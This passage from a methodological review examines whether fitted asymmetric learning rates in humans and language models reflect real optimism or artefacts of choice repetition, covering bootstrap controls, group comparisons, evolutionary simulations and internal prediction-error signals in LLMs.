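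The result with partial feedback is informative because the sample was large. The 95% confidence interval for the average asymmetry extends only to about 0.12 standard deviations above zero. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3, this rules out an average positivity bias above roughly 0.04 in these participants. But they had only 1.5 seconds to respond, whereas participants in the original experiments worked at their own pace. Time pressure might encourage people to repeat choices out of habit, and a positivity bias could be larger when people have time to think about outcomes.

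Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed the data of Palminteri and colleagues. In the group with partial feedback, the positivity bias disappeared in the hybrid model (p = 0.88). But the group had only 20 people, and by the same calculation a bias of up to 0.15 remains possible, so this result provides little evidence about whether a typical bias of 0.1 exists.

With full feedback, the hybrid model reduced the confirmation bias but did not remove it (p = 0.03). Sugawara and Katahira nevertheless concluded that the data did not support asymmetric learning, partly because the differences for the chosen and unchosen options were not significant separately. That conclusion is too strong, because confirmation bias is a claim about the combined pattern, which was significant.

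In their other reanalysis, of the risk experiment by Niv and colleagues, α− remained larger than α+ in the hybrid model (p = 0.012). Perseveration would have biased the estimates in the opposite direction, so a wrong starting value is a more plausible explanation. The models started every option at zero, the lowest possible payoff in that experiment, so participants who expected anything more would appear to learn faster from disappointments.

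Stefano Palminteri, who had co-written the studies that reported the bias, replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*. He pooled nine experiments from four papers, including Sugawara and Katahira's, for a total of 363 people and 126,192 trials. Adding a gradual choice trace significantly reduced the confirmation bias, but the bias remained in the pooled data and in most of the individual experiments. He concluded that it is a robust feature of human learning.

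The reply answers the objection that earlier models left out gradual perseveration. It doesn't address the hybrid model's own error, because it compares the estimates with zero.

### Ten experiments retested

Vidal-Perez and colleagues applied their bootstrap test to the same four papers, which they counted as ten experiments. The table shows which measures of asymmetry were significant under the older method (a hybrid model fitted by MAP and compared with zero) and under the bootstrap test. The absolute measure is α+ − α−, and the normalised measure divides this difference by the sum of α+ and α−.

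| Experiment | People | Trials each | Feedback | Older method | Bootstrap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre and colleagues, wins or nothing | 50 | 96 | Partial | Both | Both |
| Lefebvre and colleagues, wins or losses | 35 | 96 | Partial | Both | Absolute |
| Palminteri and colleagues | 20 | 192 | Partial | Normalised | Neither |
| Palminteri and colleagues | 20 | 192 | Full | Both | Both |
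| Chambon and colleagues, free and forced choices | 24 | 720 | Partial | Normalised | Normalised |
| Chambon and colleagues, free and forced choices | 24 | 640 | Full | Both | Absolute |
| Chambon and colleagues, free and forced choices | 30 | 360 | Partial | Neither | Neither |
| Chambon and colleagues, pressing or not pressing a key | 20 | 600 | Partial | Both | Both |
| Sugawara and Katahira | 143 | 192 | Partial | Neither | Neither |
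| Sugawara and Katahira | 143 | 192 | Full | Both | Neither |

The absolute bias was significant in five experiments and the normalised bias in four. Both were significant in three experiments. Compared with the older method, the absolute bias lost significance in only one experiment and the normalised bias in four. The two methods differ in their estimator as well as their benchmark, so the table can't show how much of the change comes from the benchmark.

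If everyone learned symmetrically and the experiments were independent, chance would produce five or more significant results out of ten less than once in 10,000 times, and four or more about once in 1,000. Two of the experiments used the same people, so these figures are approximate, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole set. Vidal-Perez and colleagues also averaged the results over all ten experiments and compared them with a matching average of the simulated results. Both measures were significant (p < 0.001), and the average human asymmetry was about 0.1. In a revised version, they still describe some of the biases as fragile and others as robust across studies.

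This is decent evidence that symmetric learning with perseveration doesn't explain all ten data sets, but the average of 0.1 is a less reliable estimate for people in general. The average appears to weight every experiment equally, so the two with 143 people contribute a fifth of it. If experiments were weighted by number of participants, those two would contribute 56%, and they are the largest experiments without a significant bias.

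In the last row, the older method showed a significant confirmation bias in the same choices where Sugawara and Katahira had found none. Both analyses used a hybrid model and MAP estimation, but Sugawara and Katahira's model had separate learning rates for chosen and unchosen options. The bootstrap result matches theirs. A reader who sees that a bias "survived the hybrid model" therefore needs to know which version of the model the researchers fitted.

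Researchers should also choose between the absolute and the normalised measure before they see the data. In three of the ten experiments, the bias was significant on only one of the two measures, so a researcher who chose the measure for each experiment afterwards would have found a bias in six experiments instead of four or five.

### When the correction makes a bias significant

In Lefebvre and colleagues' experiment with wins and losses, the correction had the opposite effect. The absolute asymmetry was not significantly different from zero with maximum likelihood, but it was in the bootstrap test. Vidal-Perez and colleagues report this without explaining it, but two features of the test could be responsible.

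The fit may underestimate the asymmetry, so that the simulated averages for symmetric agents are centred below zero and a t-test of the human average against zero is too strict. If the human average is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.03, a one-sided t-test gives a p-value of about 0.1. If symmetric agents average −0.02 on the same task, with the same spread, the human average is two standard deviations above theirs and p is about 0.02.

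The simulated averages may also vary less than the human ones. The t-test's standard error comes from the differences between real people, some of whom may learn more from gains and others more from losses. The agents all learn equally from gains and losses, so their estimates differ only because of chance and their other parameters. A human average that isn't significant in the t-test can then be significant when compared with the simulated averages.

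If the narrower spread is the reason, the result needs more careful interpretation. In an invented example, half of a population has a true asymmetry of 0.2 and the other half −0.2, and the estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.15. The average asymmetry is zero, but with samples of 35 people, the bootstrap test would give a significant positivity bias about 16% of the time, instead of 5%. A researcher would then be right to reject the hypothesis that everyone learns symmetrically, but wrong to conclude that people favour good news on average. Reporting the t-test alongside the bootstrap test and plotting the individual estimates would help reveal such cases.

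### What a result leaves open

A non-significant result doesn't show that people learn symmetrically. If participants have a positivity bias, agents built from the symmetric model perseverate too strongly, so their false asymmetries are too large. This makes the test conservative, and small samples make a real bias of 0.1 even harder to detect.

A significant result rejects only the simulated learner, which has a constant learning rate and a choice trace. Falling learning rates, fictive updates or noisy updates could still explain the result. Vidal-Perez and colleagues add the possibility that choosing something makes a person like it more.

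In Harada's *Learning From Success or Failure?* (2020), the choice of alternative model changed the conclusion. In the experiment, 113 students made 100 choices among four decks of cards that differed in their gains and losses. A model with constant learning rates and a term for repetition showed a clear positivity bias (t = 4.49). When Harada let the learning rates change from trial to trial, the average rates for positive and negative errors no longer differed (p = 0.94).

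Neither half of this result is as strong as it looks. The repetition term adds a constant φ to the value of the chosen deck after every choice, and with equal learning rates the update becomes

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha(r - Q) + \varphi = Q + \alpha\left(r + \frac{\varphi}{\alpha} - Q\right)$$

The φ term makes every outcome worth φ/α more. This affects choices in the same way as lowering all the starting values by that amount, so a positive φ is equivalent to a pessimistic start. It makes people stay with decks they have tried, but its influence fades with experience. At α = 0.5, only 3% of it remains for a deck that the person has chosen five times. The term therefore can't represent a lasting habit of repeating choices among familiar decks, and the positivity bias that remained after the term was included could still come from perseveration.

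The model with changing rates has a different problem. After each trial, its learning rates move towards the size of the latest prediction error:

$$\alpha^{\pm}_{t+1} = \eta^{\pm}\,|\delta_t| + (1 - \eta^{\pm})\,\alpha^{\pm}_t$$

The parameter η sets how quickly the two rates move. As printed, the equation makes both rates running averages of the same series of errors, so over a long session their means are nearly the same unless η is close to zero. The bias may therefore have disappeared because of the equation rather than anything the students did. Harada also found that neither model was best for all participants.

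A better way to test such an alternative is to run the bootstrap test with a symmetric version of it in step 1. Testing several symmetric alternatives gives several p-values, and the largest is the one to report, because a claim of asymmetric learning requires rejecting them all.

### Differences between groups

Psychiatrists and developmental psychologists use learning rates to compare groups. Vidal-Perez and colleagues mention reports of a weaker bias towards good outcomes in depression and anxiety, weaker learning from bad outcomes in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), stronger learning from rewards in problem gambling, and changes in learning asymmetry across adolescence. They warn that differences in perseveration could produce such findings.

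The earlier formula for a first choice in a model without φ shows how. In the table, every learner has a learning rate of 0.2 for both rewards and misses, and a choice-trace rate of τ = 0.4.

| | Controls | Patients who repeat more | Patients who choose more noisily |
|---|---|---|---|
| True learning rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Perseveration φ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Inverse temperature β | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
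| Fitted α+ | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Fitted α− | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In the fit, both patient groups appear to learn from misses only a third as fast as the controls, although all three groups learn the same way. A clinician who believed the fit might try to make patients more responsive to bad outcomes, when they actually differ from controls in their habits or in how consistently they choose.

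The hybrid model reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Vidal-Perez and colleagues use OCD as their example. If people with OCD perseverate more than others, the hybrid model would attribute part of the extra repetition to weaker learning from bad outcomes, even if the disorder left learning unaffected. They don't show that this has happened. None of their ten experiments compares patients with controls, and the argument holds only if the two groups actually differ in perseveration or choice noise. The argument justifies checking the published findings, but not assuming that they are wrong.

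A larger sample reduces random error but not this false difference, so large online studies of symptoms need the control more than small clinical ones do.

The bootstrap test extends easily to two groups. The researcher simulates symmetric versions of every participant, draws one simulated group from the patients' pool and one from the controls' pool, and records the difference between their averages. Repeating the draw ten thousand times gives the distribution of differences that perseveration and choice noise could produce without any difference in learning asymmetry. The researcher then compares the real difference with this distribution.

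When a study correlates asymmetry with age or symptom scores, each simulated asymmetry must be paired with the age or score of the person whose parameters produced it. One simulated data set per person gives one correlation between false asymmetry and age, and repeating this with the other data sets gives the range to expect by chance. If adolescents choose more noisily than adults, for example, the false asymmetry would probably shrink with age, and a real developmental change would have to exceed this trend.

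These controls work for groups but don't provide a corrected asymmetry for any single patient. Vidal-Perez and colleagues call for new methods that would. Until such methods exist, it is risky to base decisions about individuals on a fitted asymmetry.

### Would a positivity bias have evolved?

It is also more plausible that people have a positivity bias if the bias helps learners earn more, because natural selection could then have favoured it. This argument doesn't depend on fits to human choices.

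Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, simulated such a process with agents whose α+, α−, β, φ and τ could all vary. In each generation, 1,000 agents completed 160 trials with partial feedback. The worst 5% at choosing the better option left no descendants, and the best 5% left two each. Hoxha and colleagues examined which parameters had survived after 200 generations, and repeated the simulation 100 times in each environment. They could read the parameters directly from the agents, so they avoided the risk of confusing perseveration with asymmetry when fitting a model.

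| Environment | Runs ending with a positivity bias | Runs ending with positive φ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (95% and 5% rewarded) | 100% | 84% |
| Difficult (55% and 45%) | 100% | 0% |
| Rich (95% and 45%) | 36% | 80% |
| Two long learning periods of 80 trials | 100% | 100% |
| One reversal at a fixed time | 100% | 0% |
| 31 reversals at fixed times | 0% | 0% |

A positivity bias evolved in most environments. Hoxha and colleagues suggest that it raises the estimated value of the better option relative to the worse one, so that a few unlucky outcomes are less likely to make the agent switch. The bias did not evolve reliably where both options often gave rewards, because unrewarded choices were rare and informative. It never evolved where the better option changed every five trials, because an agent there has to react to them quickly. Perseveration evolved less consistently, because it helps once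 an agent has found the better option but is harmful before that. In every environment with reversals, the agents evolved a tendency to alternate instead.

This makes a positivity bias more plausible in advance, but it is weak evidence that people have one. The best parameters depend on the environment, and nobody knows which of these environments, if any, resembles the one in which human learning evolved. The same argument also predicts perseveration poorly. In the environment closest to the usual human experiments, with payoffs of 75% and 25% and learning periods of 20 trials, the average evolved φ was not significantly different from zero. People in such experiments clearly tend to repeat their choices, with an average φ of 2.43 in the symmetric model for Palminteri and colleagues' full-feedback group. If the simulated evolution doesn't predict this repetition, its prediction of a positivity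 bias should carry less weight than the bootstrap results.

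## Fitting the same models to language models and other opaque AI systems

A language model can do a bandit task in text. The prompt contains a description of the options, a list of earlier choices and their outcomes, and a request for the next choice. After the model chooses, a program draws the outcome, adds the choice and outcome to the list, and sends the updated prompt. The network's weights don't change during the task, so the model can learn only from the text in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The resulting record of choices and outcomes has the same form as a person's, so researchers can fit the same equations to it.

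### The optimism result for Claude

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, gave the partial-feedback task of Lefebvre and colleagues to Claude v1.3, an early language model from Anthropic. The prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each. Each machine paid 0.5 dollars or nothing, with the same probabilities as in the human experiment, and Claude visited each casino 24 times in random order. Schubert and colleagues ran this 96-choice task 50 times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0, so Claude always gave its most probable answer.

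The average estimates were α+ = 0.87 and α− = 0.10, a gap more than five times the one Lefebvre and colleagues found in people. In the published version, Schubert and colleagues identify the model as Claude-1.2 and report rates of 0.86 and 0.08. They also tested seven other models, including GPT-4 and four versions of Llama 2, and found a significant positivity bias in all of them. These models are several generations old, so the study is mostly useful as an example of the method.

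Two further experiments were based on studies of people. In the first, which gave full feedback, α+ was larger than α− for the machine Claude had chosen and smaller for the other machine, which is the pattern of confirmation bias. In the second, some lines of the prompt reported what "someone else" had played and won. The best model had learning rates of 0.35 and 0.08 for Claude's own choices and a single learning rate for the other player's.

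Schubert and colleagues then trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on many randomly generated bandit tasks. In this method, called meta-reinforcement learning, training adjusts the weights until the network can learn a new task with its weights frozen. Fits to these networks gave the same three patterns. Schubert and colleagues suggested that the optimism may be rational, because such training is known to produce nearly optimal learners.

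### Repetition as a rival explanation

None of the models fitted in the study has a perseveration term, and neither version of the paper reports a parameter recovery test. A symmetric learner that repeats its choices could therefore have produced the main result.

The earlier formula for a first choice can be used to calculate how much repetition this would take. Perseveration raises the fitted α+ and lowers the fitted α− by 2φτ/β each, so fitted rates of 0.87 and 0.10 could come from an agent that learns from all outcomes at a rate of 0.485. With β = 5 and τ = 0.4, φ would have to be 2.4, which is about the average estimated for people with the symmetric model in Palminteri and colleagues' full-feedback experiment.

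An agent that learns nothing and picks the same machine on every visit, whatever happens, can still look optimistic under the two-rate model. The model fits this behaviour best if the first win raises the machine's value almost to the maximum and later misses don't lower it, so the fitted α+ is near 1 and α− is near 0. Claude was not such an agent, because its losses from choosing worse machines fell over the session. But some learning combined with a lot of repetition would move the estimates in the same direction.

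Language models also have a reason to repeat choices that people probably lack. Schubert and colleagues noticed that Claude favoured machines labelled U or I and avoided those labelled X, Y or Z, so they excluded these letters. Weaker preferences among the remaining letters would average out over 50 runs with random labels, but not within a run, because each machine keeps its letter for all 24 visits. If Claude picks a machine partly for its letter, it will tend to pick it again after a miss, which will lower the fitted α−.

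The 50 runs don't guard against any of this, because they differ only in labels, order and payoffs. A t-test across them (t = 20.1) measures how consistently one system behaves, and an error in the fit would be just as consistent.

Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could explain the pattern. They add that experiments with people had not yet supported such an explanation, although Sugawara and Katahira had published evidence for one in 2021.

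### Equal learning from another player's choices

The preferred model in the study's last experiment has only one rate for the other player's outcomes, so it assumes symmetry. The experiment's title, "No asymmetric updating without agency", suggests instead that two rates were estimated and found to be equal. The evidence for symmetry comes from comparing this model with one that has two such rates, but the paper doesn't report their values.

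That comparison is weaker than it looks. BIC penalises the second rate, so with 240 free choices per run, the simpler model would get a probability of about 0.94 if the second rate didn't improve the predictions at all. The reported average was 0.77, so the second rate must have improved the predictions in some runs, though chance alone would produce a few such improvements.

Even if Claude did learn symmetrically from the other player, that would not show that it is optimistic about its own choices. A symmetric learner that repeats its own choices but not the other player's gives the same result, as in the human version of the task.

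### Why the trained networks don't settle it

The asymmetry found in the meta-reinforcement-learning networks may also be false, in which case it would not be independent support. Godara's fits falsely found both a positivity bias and a confirmation bias in a Bayesian learner, and a network that learns close to optimally should update its beliefs in roughly the same way. The fit could therefore return α+ above α− for these networks even if training had made them completely unbiased.

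The training also encouraged the agents to stay with what works. It discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.8 per trial. With four casinos in random order, the next visit to the same casino is on average four trials away, so a win there counted for about 0.41 of an immediate one. An agent trained this way has little reason to test the other machine. This produces repetition, but how much depends on the update rule the network learned, which nobody has extracted.

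### The control the study would need

A known-agent control for the Claude result would take four steps:

1. Fit each run by maximum likelihood with a model that has one learning rate and a choice trace.
2. Simulate many new runs from each set of estimates, with the same four casinos, 24 visits to each and the same payoff probabilities.
3. Fit the two-rate model to the simulated choices exactly as the study did. That means MAP estimation, starting values at the average reward, a nearly flat prior on the learning rates and a gamma prior on β.
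4. Compare the resulting false asymmetry with Claude's 0.77.

This would show whether the published analysis can distinguish Claude from a symmetric learner that repeats its choices. A researcher would use the hybrid model and the bootstrap test to find out whether any asymmetry remains after accounting for repetition. The simulated agents should also include a Bayesian learner and an agent with fixed letter preferences. Schubert and colleagues made their code public, which should reduce the work involved.

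### What near-deterministic choice does to the estimates

The first of these steps is difficult at temperature 0. When β is very high, a choice shows which value is higher but not by how much. If some setting of the learning rates predicts every choice correctly, the likelihood keeps rising as β grows, without reaching a maximum. The estimate of β then depends on the limit or prior the researcher sets.

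Determinism also makes a false asymmetry look more certain. Take an agent with equal rates α, values that start at 0.5 and no perseveration. After one reward and one miss from option A, A's value is

$$(0.5 + 0.5\,\alpha)(1 - \alpha) = 0.5\,(1 - \alpha^2)$$

which is always below 0.5. If the agent chooses deterministically, it must now switch to the untried option, whatever its learning rate. A system that stays has broken the rule for equal rates, and a model without φ can explain this only by making α− smaller than α+.

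The table compares four deterministic agents that have so far chosen only A. The first is the earlier symmetric agent, with α = 0.2 and τ = 0.4. Its φ and β are now very large, but still in the ratio 1.5 to 5.

| Outcomes of A so far | Symmetric, repeats choices | Symmetric, no perseveration | α+ = 0.87, α− = 0.13 | α+ = 0.20, α− = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Stays | Switches | Switches | Switches |
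| Reward, then one miss | Stays | Switches | Stays | Stays |
| Reward, then four misses | Stays | Switches | Stays | Stays |
| Reward, then five misses | Switches | Switches | Switches | Switches |

Both asymmetric agents match the repeating agent in the last three rows, although the difference between an agent's two rates is 0.74 in one case and 0.16 in the other. These choices would therefore make a researcher confident that α+ is larger but provide very little information about how much larger. Longer and more varied histories narrow the range, but the prior also narrows it, for reasons unrelated to the agent.

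In Schubert and colleagues' fits, the prior on β may have inflated α+. If the prior's second parameter is a scale, as is usual, raising β from 10 to 40 lowers the log prior by about 5.7. Raising the predicted probability of all 96 choices from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase the log-likelihood by only 4.0, so the fitted β would stay low. With a modest β, a learner will almost certainly repeat a choice after one win only if the win changes that choice's value a lot. With β = 5 and rewards of 1 or 0, an α+ of 0.2 gives a 62% chance of repeating, and an α+ of 0.87 gives 90%.

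Researchers can avoid much of this by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the two machine labels. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and anyone who runs an open model can access these probabilities. The log-odds of the two labels show how strongly the model prefers one machine on each trial. A single choice at temperature 0 doesn't show this, because the model chooses machine B whether it prefers it by 51% to 49% or by 99% to 1%.

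### Fits to newer models

Later studies confirm that repetition is a serious problem for such fits. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model on a two-option task, with 200 runs of 100 choices per condition. When both options were rewarded 25% of the time and the temperature was 0, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched options after only 3% of unrewarded choices, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of these runs, the model chose the same option at least 80 times out of 100. The first choice was nearly always option X, which the prompt mentioned first.

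Wang and colleagues fitted a model with one learning rate, so they couldn't measure an asymmetry. They allowed values of β up to 5, and the group averages in this condition were between 4.998 and 4.999. They interpret this as truly deterministic choice rather than an effect of the limit, but later say that adding perseveration might show whether the model is wrong.

A rough calculation suggests that it is. Their values start at zero, so an option rewarded 25% of the time settles around 0.25 while an untried one stays at 0. With β = 5, the log-odds of staying are 1.25, or a 78% chance. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 stayed after 97% of misses, which requires log-odds of about 3.5. In the other condition, where the better option was rewarded 75% of the time, the same calculation gives a 98% chance of staying, which matches both models' behaviour well. The learning model therefore works when the chosen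 option is rewarded often and fails when it is rewarded rarely, as expected if much of the repetition doesn't depend on reward. Adding a second learning rate without φ would probably produce another optimistic fit.

Language models may also differ from the standard learner in how they value outcomes. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, gave five bandit tasks with full feedback to four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, in 1,200 runs at temperature 0. After the learning phase, the models chose between options from different pairs. They often chose an option that had usually beaten its original partner, even when the other option on offer had a higher average reward. In one task, an ideal agent would choose the option with the better relative record 50% of the time. The models did so 72% of the time when the prompt spelled out the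 comparisons, and 58% when it didn't.

Hayes and colleagues describe this behaviour with a model in which an outcome's worth depends partly on the outcome next to it. Relative value can distort an asymmetry fit because the sign of the prediction error determines which learning rate applies. Suppose payoffs range from $12 to $39, the chosen option pays $30 and the other pays $35. On a scale from 0 to 1, the $30 is worth 0.67 in absolute terms but 0 relative to its neighbour. If the learner expected 0.5, the error is +0.17 with absolute value and −0.5 with relative value. A researcher who assumes absolute value when the learner uses relative value would therefore apply α+ to a negative error. Hayes and colleagues also tried models with separate learning rates for confirming and disconfirming outcomes, following Schubert and colleagues. Fitting a model without relative value to simulated symmetric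 learners that use it would show what false asymmetry to expect.

Task design can make repetition easier to recognise. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and language models looked for the one button out of four that was more likely to show red. Up to three buttons were unavailable on each round, so players often could not repeat a choice even if they wanted to. The fitted model included a tendency to repeat choices and a memory that could favour early or recent evidence. It had no separate rates for gains and losses because a red light is neither a gain nor a loss.

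Their results also limit how far the older studies generalise. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 picked buttons almost independently of the evidence, and its final choice after 15 rounds had an average probability of 52% of being correct. This rose to 80% when it could reason at length first. Schubert and colleagues' prompts ended just before the machine's letter, and Wang and colleagues limited answers to one token, a short unit of text. A model that first writes out a tally of wins and misses may follow a quite different rule, so a learning rate estimated from immediate answers may not describe it.

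### Outcomes in the prompt and rewards in training

All these fits concern outcomes described in a prompt, not the rewards that developers use to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a score that a program or another model gives to the network's answers, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. "Machine B delivered 0.5 dollars" is only a sentence in the prompt, so Claude received no money, and no algorithm changed its weights when the machine paid nothing.

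A learning asymmetry fitted to the prompted task is therefore not direct evidence of how training weighted good and bad scores. Two of the Llama 2 models that Schubert and colleagues tested had only learned to predict text, without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both still showed the fitted optimism, which can't have reflected a weighting of training rewards because their training used no rewards. The meta-reinforcement-learning networks did learn from rewards. Their fitted learning rates were also unequal, although the standard actor–critic algorithm used to train them treats positive and negative errors the same.

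Training can still affect how a model responds to outcomes in a prompt. Across the four Llama 2 models, the fitted asymmetry was 0.21 larger with RLHF, and it fell by 0.0043 for each additional billion parameters. But four models is a small sample, and RLHF may have changed how much they repeat their choices instead of how they learn. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes a model worse at predicting human choices, and that more deterministic answers alone don't explain this. Two versions of one model can therefore differ in several ways at once, and a fit with two learning rates and β has only three parameters to describe them all.

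A gain–loss asymmetry measured through prompts can also depend on how the researcher asks. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various amounts. When each amount came in a separate prompt, most models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only halfway to the bottom. When two of the models rated all the amounts in one prompt, the asymmetry disappeared in one and reversed in the other. It also largely disappeared when the models chose between gambles. The tasks don't require learning, so the asymmetry is closer to a difference in reward weights than in learning rates. A model with no assistant training also rated gains as more intense, though Marks and Vollberg call that result preliminary.

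To find out how training weighted gains and losses, a researcher needs the training code and the logged scores. An outsider could at best look for a connection between this weighting and a model's behaviour by training copies of a small open model, weighting bad scores differently for each, and giving them all the same bandit task.

### Signals inside the network

An open language model does offer something a human participant doesn't: a researcher can record all its internal activity and change it. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, used this to look for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B. They looked for temporal-difference errors, which extend the usual prediction error to tasks with several steps:

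$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_a Q(\text{next state}, a) - Q(\text{current state, chosen action})$$

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. A simple bandit task has no next state, so δ is the usual prediction error.

In the first task Demircan and colleagues gave Llama, it made two choices in a row and received a reward after the second. They fitted its choices with a standard learning model and computed the errors that model would have made. They then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features, and searched all 80 layers for features that rose and fell with these errors. The strongest correlation was 0.58.

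They also set this feature to zero, which made Llama earn less and made its choices less like those of the learning model. Switching off a feature in the same layer that was unrelated to the errors did not make Llama's choices less like the learning model's. Pushing the error-like feature to a strongly negative value weakened the match between later activity and the learning model's values and errors. These results improve on a fit to choices alone because they show that Llama's behaviour depends on an error-like signal, which a system that merely repeated its earlier choices would not need.

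The signal is still not a log of prediction errors. The reference errors came from a fitted model and have all the problems of such models. Demircan and colleagues compared that model with one based only on repetition, which did much worse, but not with one that combined learning and repetition. They suggest adding a preference for repetition in future work. The feature and the computed errors also correlate at 0.58, so they share only about a third of their variance, and this was the best match among a great many features.

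Correlation is also a poor test of asymmetry. In the earlier ten-trial example, a symmetric model's errors had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a strongly asymmetric agent. To compare learning from good and bad surprises, we would need to know the sizes of the errors and of the changes in value that follow them. The features give no natural scale for either, and since they can't take negative values, positive and negative errors may well appear in different features with different scales.

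In another experiment, Demircan and colleagues had Llama read records of simple programs learning to cross a grid and predict their next moves. This is closer to a test on a known agent, because the reference errors came from programs whose learning rule was known. Several features in Llama had correlations of at least 0.75 with these errors. But Llama may track the programs' errors without using them to update values of its own. In a third task, which had no rewards, they found features that matched errors in predicting which items would appear later. Such features may therefore reflect prediction errors in general, including errors about rewards.

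Follow-up work has a similar gap between the signal and the reference. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of "dopamine neurons" whose activity reflects temporal-difference errors while a model solves problems. The researchers stopped the model after each paragraph and had it finish the answer many times to estimate its chance of success. They took the change in this chance from one paragraph to the next as the reference error. This measures how much a paragraph helped, which can differ from the change in the model's own estimate of success. An overconfident model could be close to failing without any internal negative prediction error. The researchers also excluded changes of 0.3 or less when training their probe, so it did not learn from small errors. Guiomar and colleagues found activity in the open model gpt-oss-20b that follows the beliefs in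 their behavioural model, but their reference also came from a fit.

A transformer can contain true prediction errors if someone sets its weights to compute them. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a proof that, with certain weights, each layer of a simplified transformer performs one step of temporal-difference learning on everything in the prompt:

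$$\delta_{l,i} = R_{i+1} + \gamma V_l(s_{i+1}) - V_l(s_i), \qquad w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_i \delta_{l,i}\,\phi(s_i)$$

Here φ(s) is a set of numbers that describes the state s, and R is a reward. V(s) is the network's estimate of the state's value after layer l, calculated as the sum of the numbers in φ(s) weighted by w. Each δ is the prediction error for one step in the prompt's list of outcomes. Even in this transparent case, the network computes many errors per trial, because every layer goes through the whole list again. With 20 outcomes and 10 layers, it computes 200 errors. The trial-by-trial learner in the behavioural fits may therefore be the wrong picture of how a transformer learns from a prompt, even when the two make similar choices.

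Such a network would be a good test of the search for internal signals. A researcher could build one version that learns equally from positive and negative errors and another that doesn't, then have an analyst apply the method of Demircan and colleagues without knowing which is which. If the analyst couldn't identify the asymmetric network, a similar analysis of Llama or Claude would not be informative about asymmetry either.
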